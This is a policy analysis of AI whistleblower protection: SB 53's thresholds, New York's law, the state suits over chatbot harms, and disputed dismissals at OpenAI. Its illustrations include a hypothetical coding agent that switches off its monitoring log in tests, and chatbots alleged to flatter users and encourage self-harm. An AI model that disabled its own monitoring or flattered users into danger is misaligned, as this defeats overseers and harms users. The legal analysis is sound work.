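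**Early findings are uncertain.** A test may contain a bug, or later training may remove the ability that worried the tester. Frequent false alarms would waste companies' and regulators' time. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Livingston v. Wyeth, Incorporated, et al* (2008) welcomed a ruling that required a reasonable, objective basis for suspecting fraud. The judges emphasised that Livingston's fears had not come true.

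Requiring reasonable grounds is sensible, and every AI law and bill discussed so far has a similar requirement. Judging a warning by what happened next is less fair, because a good warning may prevent the harm it predicts. Protection also restricts the company less than the objection implies. It stops the employer from punishing the person who made the report, but does not force it to accept the finding or delay a launch.

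**Reports can expose trade secrets or model weights.** LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* supports broader protection but treats this as a serious objection. If the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's weights by hiring an employee who had access to them. Publishing the details of a dangerous ability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

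LawAI proposes protecting confidential reports to a government office that can handle them securely. That should answer most of the objection, since an employee can usually describe a danger without handing over the model's weights. Bommasani and colleagues add that AI companies' practices are still so immature that the companies could become more open with little or no harm to security or trade secrets.

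Since 2016, federal trade secret law has given immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Someone who reports a danger that breaks no rule may therefore be protected from dismissal under SB 53 but have no federal immunity for revealing a trade secret. Congress could fix this by extending the immunity to reports of serious danger.

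**Ordinary research disagreements could become legal disputes.** AI researchers often disagree about which training method is safer or whether a test result matters. If every such disagreement could support a lawsuit, managers might hesitate to overrule anyone. The board that first heard Chambers's appeal had a similar concern. It treated her statements as disagreement with a policy, and it would protect such disagreement only if no reasonable person could defend the policy.

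The Federal Circuit rejected that approach in 2008, because someone who disagrees with a policy may also be revealing a danger it creates. The federal statute now makes much the same distinction. The passage quoted in *Turner v. Good* excludes communications about lawful policy decisions unless the employee reasonably believes they reveal a violation or a substantial and specific danger. Under that rule, "we should spend more on safety" would not qualify, but "the filter failed 40 of 100 tests and we launch on Monday" probably would if the failures could seriously hurt people.

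The rule could leave some correct warnings unprotected. For example, a researcher may believe that a whole approach to training will eventually produce models that deceive their developers. A court would probably find that warning too general and too remote to protect, even if the researcher later turned out to be right.

**Violations of law are easier to define.** Legislators may prefer to protect only reports of illegality, as Congress did in Sarbanes-Oxley. An employer can then check the rules to see which reports it must not punish, and judges don't have to estimate the chance of a disaster. The House draft's definition of an "AI violation" takes the same approach.

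Protecting only reports of violations works well where detailed rules exist, as they do for nuclear reactors. Few rules apply to an unreleased AI model, and in Europe the AI Act's research exemption makes it unclear whether some of those apply. Such protection would therefore be weakest before release, when a warning could do the most good. LawAI recommends that AI whistleblower law protect warnings of danger, as Illinois's general whistleblower law does.

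Legislators who want more certainty could settle the 1% case in the law. The law could require courts to weigh the likelihood of a disaster against its size, and allow an employee to assume that the company will follow its current plans.

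## Should protection cover smaller harms after release?

Whistleblower protection should cover serious harm to individuals after a model's release, as well as catastrophes. Most of the harm blamed on chatbots so far is too small, too spread out or of the wrong kind to count under the special AI laws. General whistleblower law covers much of it, because it protects employees who report breaches of consumer, privacy or discrimination law. The main gap is in states such as California and Connecticut, where an employee may have no protection for reporting a danger to people's health that breaks no law.

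These harms can be grave for the people who suffer them, though the examples here are still allegations. OpenAI faces dozens of private lawsuits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Opsahl (2026) reports in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* that Iowa's suit cites two family tragedies. In one, parents say ChatGPT encouraged their child to commit suicide. In the other, parents say it told their teenage son that a combination of drugs was safe, and the drugs killed him. Florida's complaint also alleges harms involving mass shootings, financial fraud and cognitive decline, according to PPC Land.

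### Why chatbot harms fall below the thresholds

California's SB 53 protects warnings of danger only if they concern a catastrophic risk. Such a risk must involve harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which the model does one of a few things listed in the law. Chatbot harms usually meet none of these conditions.

The Institute for Law & AI points out that, under this wording, a risk of 49 deaths is too small to report to the government, even if a large developer is doing nothing about it. The institute calls the threshold unprecedented and notes that New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, agrees and adds that the threshold is arbitrary and hard to prove. Luskin also compares it with the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial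 law that protects whistleblowers without requiring a minimum sum. New York's law is the better comparison because it covers dangers as well as violations.

The single-incident rule excludes even more. If a chatbot has 100 million weekly users and its medical advice seriously injures one in a million of them each week, it injures 100 people a week, or 5,200 a year. The yearly total doesn't count under the rule, because each injury follows from a separate conversation and so no single incident injures more than one person.

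SB 53 requires an incident in which the *model* does something on the list, so it is more natural to treat each conversation as an incident than to treat the launch as one. But one launch decision could hurt many people, and an employee might argue that releasing a faulty model is itself the single incident. In November 2025 two legal groups filed seven lawsuits over harm to teenagers and adults, alleging that OpenAI had released its GPT-4o model too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", meaning that it flattered and agreed with users too readily (MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025)).

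Another problem is that the list leaves out encouraging suicide, feeding a delusion and giving bad medical advice. Murder is on the list, but California treats encouraging suicide as a separate crime. The list also covers crimes only if the model acted without human oversight, and the company could argue that there was oversight because the user was typing the prompts.

Fraud comes closer to being covered, because the list includes theft by false pretences. If a model swindled 100,000 people out of $5,000 each without human supervision, the loss would be $500 million, half the $1 billion threshold. If a criminal directed the model, the fraud would not count, however large the loss.

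This exclusion of attacks that a human directs is hard to defend on principle, because SB 53 does cover expert help with a biological weapon, where a human usually directs the attack. Legislators may have wanted to leave ordinary crime to the criminal law, since criminals also use general-purpose tools such as phones and spreadsheets. But the reasoning for covering help with biological weapons should also apply when a model lets one person carry out a cyberattack that once needed a skilled team.

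### What the attorneys general's suits add

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They mainly allege that the company presented its products as safe when they were harmful, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The suits help show which complaints about a chatbot could be reports of illegal conduct, although they are not about whistleblower protection.

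OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It told the Associated Press that its ChatGPT version for teenagers has safeguards against content about self-harm, violence and eating disorders, and that teenagers use ChatGPT for an average of under 15 minutes a day (Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The heaviest users, who may be most at risk, could spend much longer than that.

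The table pairs invented examples of what an employee might notice with duties that the states say OpenAI has breached. The duties are drawn from Zweifel-Keegan's account of the suits in *A view from DC*.

| What an employee might notice | Legal duty | State |
|---|---|---|
| Tests show that the chatbot gives teenagers advice on self-harm, while the company advertises it as suitable for them | Not to make false statements about safety | Arizona |
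| The company makes the chatbot flatter people so that they come to depend on it, and does not tell them | Not to hide important facts from consumers | Arizona |
| The chatbot gives medical advice that nobody has checked | Not to treat consumers unfairly | Arizona |
| The company collects teenagers' data for targeted advertising | Children's and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act | Arkansas |
| A feature keeps minors online much longer, without the required consent | Consumer privacy law | Montana |
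| A flaw in the design makes the product dangerous | Common-law duties on negligence and defective design | Arkansas |

Nebraska also relies on its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026).

California's general whistleblower law could protect most reports like these, whatever the employee's job. A report that cites a Californian or federal law would be safest, since a court might not accept one about a breach of Arizona law. California bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces a similar federal ban.

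Negligence and defective design are mostly governed by common law, which judges develop case by case. California's general whistleblower law protects reports about violations of statutes, rules and regulations. An employee who reports only that a product is badly designed may therefore have no protection, even if an injured customer could win damages over the same flaw.

Consumer law also makes protection depend on what the company has told the public. If a company advertises its chatbot as safe for teenagers, an employee with contrary test results can report a false statement. Without that claim, the same results may show only that the product is dangerous, and the employee would need to make the less certain argument that the company was treating consumers unfairly or hiding something important.

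Discrimination is often easier to report because detailed laws already cover it. An engineer who finds that a recruitment tool scores women lower can cite federal employment law. But a chatbot that gives vaguer health advice to people who write in poor English might not break any law.

Zweifel-Keegan says the states in these cases already rely on a limited set of shared evidence that includes chat logs and whistleblower accounts. Florida, which sued in June, accuses OpenAI of "suppressing internal safety warnings" (Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Showing that the company knew about a pattern requires an insider or an internal document, because a chat log only shows what a model told one person.

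Some attorneys general want broader protection than many states' laws provide. In a letter dated 3 August 2026 about the Hugging Face break-in, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and 14 other states told OpenAI not to punish anyone for reporting "any unlawful or harmful activities". Six of the eight states that sued in October had signed the letter. The word "harmful" would cover a danger that breaks no law, but a letter cannot create a legal right. An employee punished for reporting such a danger would still need a statute that covered the report.

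### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, lost her job in January 2026. She had opposed the launch of an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which Sam Altman announced in October 2025, according to TechSpot.

OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister after a leave of absence, saying that she had discriminated against a male employee (Landymore, *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, citing the Wall Street Journal). She told the Journal that the allegation was "absolutely false" (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*).

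Whether California law protected her objections depends on exactly what she told her colleagues. Sexual content in a chatbot is not a catastrophic risk, so SB 53's protection for warnings of danger would not apply. The general law would not protect an argument that adult mode was unwise or bad for users. It could protect a warning that weak age checks would expose children to sexual material, if she had reasonable cause to believe that this would break a law. Raising such problems was part of her job, but the general law also protects reports that employees make as part of their duties.

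In New York, an employee in her position might have been protected for warning that the feature would seriously harm children's health, even if the launch was legal.

The case is weak evidence that companies retaliate against people who raise these concerns, because the reason for the dismissal is still in dispute. It is better evidence that protection can depend on wording, since two executives could object to the same launch for the same reason and only the one who mentioned a legal violation might be protected. A lower threshold would remove that difference, but a court would still have to decide why the company dismissed the employee in this case.

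### The debate before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's misuse-detection systems flagged the account of a ChatGPT user in Canada, and the company banned it (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). The user had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the police, and management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

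On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed two relatives at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then committed suicide (DW).

The Standard, also citing the Journal, reports that some of the employees saw the messages as a sign of real violence and urged their leaders to alert the authorities. OpenAI said that it refers users to the police only when there is an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that it had found no credible or imminent planning (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). It defends this policy by arguing that alerting the police more often could cause unintended harm. In April, Altman apologised to the town in a letter (Fortune, 2026).

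None of these accounts describes OpenAI punishing an employee over the debate, so the case is not an example of retaliation. But an employee who had contacted the police against management's wishes would have been in a difficult legal position.

SB 53 would not have covered the danger. The Standard reports eight dead and 27 injured, a total of 35, which is well below the threshold. Even a toll of 100 would not have qualified, because a person carried out the attack and did not use any of the listed kinds of weapon. California's general whistleblower law would have required a violation of law, and it is not obvious that OpenAI broke one by not sharing the messages.

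New York's law would have given the employee a better argument. It covers an employer's policy or practice that poses a substantial and specific danger, and the employee could have argued that OpenAI's strict rule on contacting the police was such a policy. OpenAI would have answered that the danger came from the user. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act might fit better still, since it covers a failure to respond appropriately to a danger. OpenAI had seen the messages and decided how to respond, so the employee would at least have known what that response was.

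The shooting alone does not justify sending every such report to the police. Many people write about violence without intending any, and one case cannot show how many of them a looser rule would have exposed to a police visit. But an employee can have reasonable grounds for a warning even if most similar warnings are false alarms, so legislators can protect the employee without deciding when companies must call the police.

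### Arguments for a high threshold

Supporters of a high threshold can say that it sets a clear limit. "More than 50 deaths or serious injuries" sounds more precise than "substantial and specific danger", a phrase courts have argued over for decades. But an employee who reports a future danger has to estimate how many people it might hurt, and a precise number doesn't make that easier. Luskin expects companies to exploit the definition's qualifications in court. For example, Luskin doubts whether it covers harm from human error or a design weakness.

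A high threshold also keeps ordinary product disputes out of court. Chatbots make mistakes constantly, and staff often disagree about how cautious or friendly one should be. If every complaint about a bad answer were protected, managers would struggle to discipline any employee who had complained. This is a good reason to exclude trivial harms, but it does not justify a threshold of 50 people, because a rule that required a specific fault and a real prospect of serious injury would also exclude most of these disputes.

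Politics may be the best explanation for the threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and legislators narrowed SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns. If a broader bill would have failed, narrowing SB 53 protected more people.

That argument may be weaker now, because chatbot harms worry politicians in both parties. Gantt notes that more than thirty senators from both parties belong to the Senate's whistleblower caucus, and the federal bill, which has no minimum number of deaths, has sponsors from both parties. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October are Republicans, and the eighth, Arizona's, is a Democrat. A coalition of 42 attorneys general had subpoenaed OpenAI in June over its treatment of minors and other matters, though Uko stresses that this was a request for information, not a finding of wrongdoing. But Congress has not passed the federal bill,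 so we don't yet know whether a lower threshold can become law.

### Arguments for a low threshold

The best argument for a low threshold is that these harms are already happening and companies can measure them by counting complaints, sampling conversations and comparing the results before and after an update. An employee who reports that dangerous medical answers doubled after an update has much firmer evidence than someone who forecasts a catastrophe, so it would be odd to protect only the person making the forecast.

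Measuring how often a chatbot says something dangerous is easier than proving that it hurt anyone. People who are already suicidal or delusional may turn to a chatbot because they are in distress, so a troubling conversation before a death does not prove that the chatbot contributed. Whistleblower law can allow for this uncertainty by protecting employees who had reasonable grounds to believe that the chatbot contributed to harm. A careful employee would compare the figures with those for an earlier model or a similar group of users.

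Gantt considers chatbots that foster emotional attachment and contribute to psychotic episodes "certainly" a substantial and specific danger, though probably not a catastrophic risk. "Certainly" is too confident. A general worry that users are becoming attached to a chatbot might be too vague to qualify, as similar complaints have been in cases about federal employees. A report that a particular model agreed with users' paranoid beliefs in 30 of 100 test conversations would have a much better chance.

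Opponents could reply that outsiders can already see these harms, so insiders' reports are less necessary. Families have chat logs, journalists investigate, and the attorneys general sued even though AI staff had no special protection. But outsiders would not usually know whether managers had rejected a fix. The whistleblowers in the suits spoke up without strong protection, but nobody can count the people who stayed silent.

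Luskin thinks AI employees in California already have significant rights, because they can sue over a dismissal that violates public policy. That helps, but California's courts require the policy to be based on a constitution, statute or regulation. So someone who reports a danger that no rule addresses could face much the same problem as under the general whistleblower law.

The two sides' arguments are easier to reconcile if legislators separate a company's duties from an employee's protection. SB 53 uses the same definition of catastrophic risk for both. A high threshold makes sense for duties such as publishing a safety framework, which apply whether or not anything has gone wrong and cost a company much more than protecting an employee does.

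California and Connecticut could therefore keep the high threshold for companies' duties and adopt New York's test for employees' reports. That would protect a warning about a specific fault that could seriously injure one person. It would not cover most complaints about discrimination, privacy or small financial losses, because they do not threaten anyone's health or safety. Employees making those complaints would still need to point to a violation, but many more laws already cover those harms.

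## How does splitting work between teams affect reporting?

Splitting work between teams makes reporting less likely, mainly because it also splits the evidence. Each team sees only part of a danger, which may look harmless or may not give anyone reasonable cause to believe that a disaster is possible. People may also feel less responsible when they know others have seen the same thing, though the evidence from real workplaces is mixed. California's SB 53 adds to the problem because its protection for warnings of danger covers only employees with certain duties, not contractors or outside evaluators.

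### One danger in five pieces

Suppose a large frontier developer in California is about to release a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software by itself. The company's staff already use the agent, and five people each know something different about it.

A safety tester has found that the agent switched off its monitoring log in 6 of 200 tests. A product engineer knows that staff run the agent 10,000 times a day and that several hospitals plan to let it change their computer systems without anyone's approval. A security engineer knows that the agent's account can reach the servers holding the model's weights. A contractor who reviews transcripts has noticed unexplained gaps in the logs from everyday use. A researcher at an outside evaluation firm knows that an older version never switched off its log, so the fault must be new.

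If the agent behaves at work as it did in the tests, it switches off its log about 300 times a day (3% of 10,000). Neither the tester nor the product engineer can work that out alone. The tester also doesn't know about the hospitals, so they would struggle to explain how more than 50 people could be hurt. The product engineer knows the tool is popular but not that it switches off its log.

Not knowing what other teams have done can also help an employee's claim. If another team had already fixed the fault without telling the tester, the tester's warning would be wrong but could still be protected.

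The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 may not protect employees who report a danger based on partial evidence. The law requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, which covered employees can use if they believe in good faith that there is a danger. But to win a retaliation claim, they need reasonable cause for that belief. An employee could therefore use the channel properly, be identified and punished, and have no claim under SB 53.

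Managers may not have complete information either. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a knowledge gap between the people who carry out a company's safety framework and almost everyone else, including senior managers, the board and other employees.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of problem "structural secrecy" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Vaughan argued that NASA's division of labour, hierarchy and reporting rules hid information even when nobody meant to conceal it. Reports got shorter as they moved up, so senior officials saw conclusions without the doubts behind them. The night before the launch, 34 engineers and managers in three places discussed by telephone whether the cold would damage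 the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Some who had doubts kept quiet because seals were not their area.

Vaughan's account fits the coding agent well, but it is a single case reconstructed after a disaster, so it cannot show how often structural secrecy hides a serious danger. AI companies also differ from NASA in the 1980s. Their staff share code and chat channels, which should help information spread, but companies may restrict who can see their most sensitive work. The engineers who knew most about the seals did object the night before the launch, and their managers overruled them. Protection from retaliation helps people speak up, but it does not require anyone to listen to them.

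### Does anyone feel responsible?

In 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané tested whether people are less likely to act when there are other witnesses. Students sat in separate rooms and discussed college life over an intercom. One participant, actually a recorded voice, then seemed to have a seizure. Of the 13 students who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of the 26 who thought one other person was listening and 31% of the 13 who thought four others were. Students who thought others were listening could assume that somebody else had already acted, which Darley and Latané called *diffusion of responsibility*.

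The groups were small, and the setting was very different from an AI company. The students were strangers who couldn't talk to each other and had only minutes to decide. They risked almost nothing by getting help, whereas an engineer who reports an employer may lose their career. But people who see a test result posted in a channel with 300 members may make the same assumption, that someone more senior is dealing with it.

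In a 2011 review of bystander experiments, Peter Fischer and colleagues found that the presence of others did less to discourage people from helping when the emergency was clearly dangerous. If that carries over to AI developers, employees should be most likely to leave reporting to someone else early in a model's life cycle, when warning signs are easiest to explain away.

Janelle Dozier and Marcia Miceli applied the bystander research to whistleblowing in 1985. They suggested that employees first decide whether something is wrong, then whether it is their responsibility to act. Workplace studies only partly support this. Miceli and Janet Near's 1988 analysis of surveys of US federal employees found that those who had seen wrongdoing were more likely to report it if they belonged to a larger work group. In a 1991 study of internal auditors, Miceli, Near and Charles Schwenk found that auditors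 were more likely to report wrongdoing when few other people had seen it, and also when they felt that morality or their role required them to report it.

These findings are compatible if reporting depends on how many people saw the problem and whose job it was, rather than on team size. The surveys rely on people's own accounts, though, and mostly concern waste, theft and fraud that had already happened, so they offer little evidence about reporting harms that are only predicted. They do show that silence is common. In a 1980 survey of more than 8,000 federal employees, about 70% of those who had seen illegal or wasteful activity told nobody in a position to act.

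The closest evidence on AI comes from *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), for which David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, universities and open-source projects. Many did not think the questions in ethics guidelines were theirs to answer. Engineers built one module of a larger system, and often saw possible harm as a matter for whoever worked on it before or after them. The study can't show how common this attitude is at frontier developers, which have dedicated safety teams. But such teams may make it easier for a product engineer to think of danger as another team's job.

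Groups sometimes do raise concerns. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the account of the future Tumbler Ridge attacker, and some urged their managers to contact the police. But they had all seen the same messages, while each of the five people in the coding agent case has seen only part of the problem.

### How far does "covered employee" reach?

SB 53 could increase or reduce an employee's sense of responsibility for reporting, depending on whether it covers them. It protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" when they warn of danger. Those employees have a clear reason to report, but others may conclude that reporting is risky and not their job.

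The Institute for Law & AI says the phrase could be read to cover anyone with any responsibility for information security, because one of the listed incidents is unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes harm. That could be a large share of the staff. Read more narrowly, it covers only the safety team, or only the members who work on catastrophic risk. The institute thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but that a court may have to decide.

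The law's wording favours a fairly broad reading. "Addressing" a risk is different from assessing it, and an engineer who protects the weights from theft is directly addressing the risk of a listed incident. The narrowest reading would exclude that engineer because of the department they work in.

The bill's history is a reason not to read the phrase much more broadly. An earlier draft covered every employee, and legislators replaced that wording with this phrase. If a court held that anyone who must keep a password safe is "responsible" for the risk of theft, the change would have had almost no effect.

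A sensible middle position is to ask whether the employee's assigned work includes measuring or reducing the risk of a listed incident. The safety tester and the engineer who guards the weights would qualify, but a technician who repairs office laptops would not. An employee who looks for misuse after release would qualify if the job included looking for attempts to make biological weapons, but might not if it covered only self-harm.

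The product engineer is the hardest case. Within a month, the same person could build both the agent's menus and the screen on which a human approves its actions. Building the menus would not qualify, but building the approval screen might, because human approval reduces the risk that the agent acts without control.

People also change teams as a model moves towards release. Suppose the tester joins the product team in January and reports the monitoring fault in March. The company could say that the tester was no longer responsible for such risks. The tester could answer that the law should protect people who report what they learned while they were responsible. Otherwise a company could remove protection by reassigning anyone who seemed worried. Legislators could avoid this dispute by covering anyone who was responsible for such risks when they learned of the danger.

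### Why SB 53 leaves out contractors

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of contractors from the bill among the changes legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. According to the San Francisco Public Press, early drafts also covered board members and corporate officers, and the new wording appeared between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the final votes. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, later told the outlet he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved.

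Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, explained to the outlet that AI companies were worried about bad publicity and leaks of trade secrets, and that the more people a law protects, the more of them might use it unfairly. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, called the result disappointing.

SB 53 protects only reports made inside the company or to the state attorney general or a federal authority. Gandhi's concern would be stronger if the law also protected statements to the press. Extending the law to contractors would give officials more reports to read, some of them poor, but it would not give anyone a right to publish a trade secret. Contractors already have the access they would need to leak one, whether or not the law protects their warnings.

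SB 53's omission of contractors matters because AI companies rely heavily on them. The San Francisco Public Press reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the industry, and that federal whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways cover contractors. Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a catastrophic danger that has not yet hurt anyone, so the outlet goes too far in saying that the law protects nobody before harm occurs. It is right that a contractor with the same evidence cannot rely on the law.

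Some people whom companies call contractors may legally be employees. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that those who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue this. It could be a good argument in California, where the Labor Code generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. The company must show, among other things, that the work falls outside its usual business, and reviewing a model's transcripts is close to the centre of an AI developer's business. But the presumption has many exceptions, and the contractor would find out whether it applied only after losing the work.

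### When reporting risks is the job

Safety testers face a different difficulty, because some courts have held that employees who report problems as part of their normal duties are not whistleblowers.

In *Willis v. Department of Agriculture* (1998), the Federal Circuit held that a federal employee who checked whether farms were following their conservation plans was not protected for reporting that some were not, because such reports were part of the employee's everyday work. In *McKenzie v. Renberg's* (1996), the Tenth Circuit took a similar view of a personnel director at a private company who warned the company that it might be breaking overtime law. The director's job was to watch for such problems, and the court thought an employee had to step outside that role before the law applied.

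There is some reason to deny whistleblower protection to reports that employees make as part of their routine work. A compliance officer may write hundreds of critical reports a year, and if each one is a protected disclosure, almost any dismissal will come soon after one and could look like retaliation. But the rule leaves the people who know most about a danger with the least protection. It also encourages them to report outside the company, since a report to a regulator is less likely to be part of their routine work.

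The Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, took the opposite view in *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems* (1984). Mackowiak was a quality-control inspector for a contractor at a nuclear plant under construction in Washington State, and had raised safety problems inside the company. The court held that federal nuclear law protected such complaints. It reasoned that inspectors will sometimes cause their employers expense and delay, and that the safety rules cannot work if an employer can dismiss them for doing their jobs too well. Later that year, the Fifth Circuit held in another inspector's case that purely internal complaints were not protected. Congress settled the matter in 1992 by protecting internal complaints.

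Congress also changed the law for federal employees in 2012, so that reporting something in the normal course of work no longer rules out protection. Employees whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing still have to meet a stricter test.

An AI safety tester is in much the same position as Mackowiak, and California's general whistleblower law expressly protects disclosures that are part of an employee's duties. SB 53 could hardly exclude such disclosures, because its protection for warnings of danger covers only people whose job is to deal with those risks. A tester may still find it hard to prove why they were dismissed. The company can say that the reason was poor judgement or slow work, and the timing of any one report proves little when the tester raises concerns every week.

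### How the five would fare

Suppose that each of the five reports their piece to a manager, hears nothing, writes to the state attorney general and then loses the work. Suppose also that the company has broken no law. The table shows whether each could be protected for reporting the danger if they work in California and if they work in New York.

| Person | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tester | Yes, with reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe | Yes, with a reasonable belief in a serious danger |
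| Product engineer | Probably not | Yes, on the same test |
| Security engineer | Probably, since the job includes guarding the weights | Yes, on the same test |
| Contractor | No, unless legally an employee | Yes, if working as an individual |
| Outside evaluator | No | Probably not, because the danger comes from the developer and not from the evaluator's own employer |

Having the right job does not guarantee protection, because each of the five employees knows only part of the problem. The security engineer knows that the agent can reach the weights but has no reason to think it would misuse that access. The tester has the best chance of being protected, and talking to the other four would make that chance much better.

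The law does little to protect those conversations. SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to a manager with authority over them, or to another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not extend that protection to reports made to a colleague who merely knows something useful, a contractor, or an outside evaluator. So the tester may be protected for reporting the danger to the attorney general, but not for the conversations that would show how serious it was.

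### Protecting anyone with access under a written agreement

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to change the AI Whistleblower Protection Act so that it covers anyone, including an outside evaluator, whom a developer has given access to a non-public AI system or related safety information under a written agreement.

The proposal would also extend the ban on retaliation to any organisation that can influence the person's work for the developer through a written contract. An evaluator could then have a claim against the developer as well as the evaluation firm. Outsiders could sue directly in federal court if the Labor Department's complaints process does not suit them.

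One precedent is *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), in which the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower protections cover employees of a public company's contractors. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies that managed Fidelity's mutual funds. The funds were public companies but, as is usual for mutual funds, had no employees. Lawson and Zang said that they had suffered retaliation for reporting problems with the funds' finances or disclosures. The court rejected their employers' argument that the Act protected only a public company's own staff. The majority noted that Congress had passed the Act after the Enron scandal, in which outside accountants were among those who might have raised the alarm.

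Many claims had already failed because the law defined covered employers narrowly. Gitau and colleagues cite Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, who complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley cases, many of them because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the Act to subsidiaries in 2010. Another federal law protects employees of government contractors and grant recipients when they report wrongdoing.

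*Lawson* partly supports the idea that protection should depend on the work someone does, but Lawson and Zang sued their own employers. An outside evaluator's main fear may be that the developer will stop giving the firm access. A small organisation could then lose its most important work, even if it never dismissed anyone. The usual remedies do not fit that loss, since an unpaid evaluator has no back pay to recover. A court could order the developer to restore access, but judges may hesitate to do that with an unreleased model, especially if the developer says that the evaluator leaked something. Damages paid to the firm would be more practical.

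The proposed wording may also be too broad. Thousands of customers may accept written terms to try a model before its general release, and each might count as having access under a written agreement. Congress could limit the category to people who receive access to test, audit or review the system, which would still include every evaluator Gitau and colleagues have in mind.

### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

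At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

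When the news broke, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The company later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

The researchers answered on 8 October with an open letter to three of OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs". They said that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still writing its policies as the work went on. They also denied being the source of a September press report about a new technique that could make OpenAI's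 models harder to monitor.

Korbak and Balesni give different accounts of why they were dismissed. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) report that OpenAI told Balesni he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, he had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

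Wang says the reason she heard was her access to an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. IT did not, and the executive's messages kept appearing among her own. She says that when she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI replied publicly on 9 October that a "thorough investigation" had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI did not describe the violations.

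Later that month, OpenAI was reported to have dismissed the researchers after checking their personal phones and finding that they had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

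Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. They called the three dismissed employees "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what the employees had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They requested answers by 13 November.

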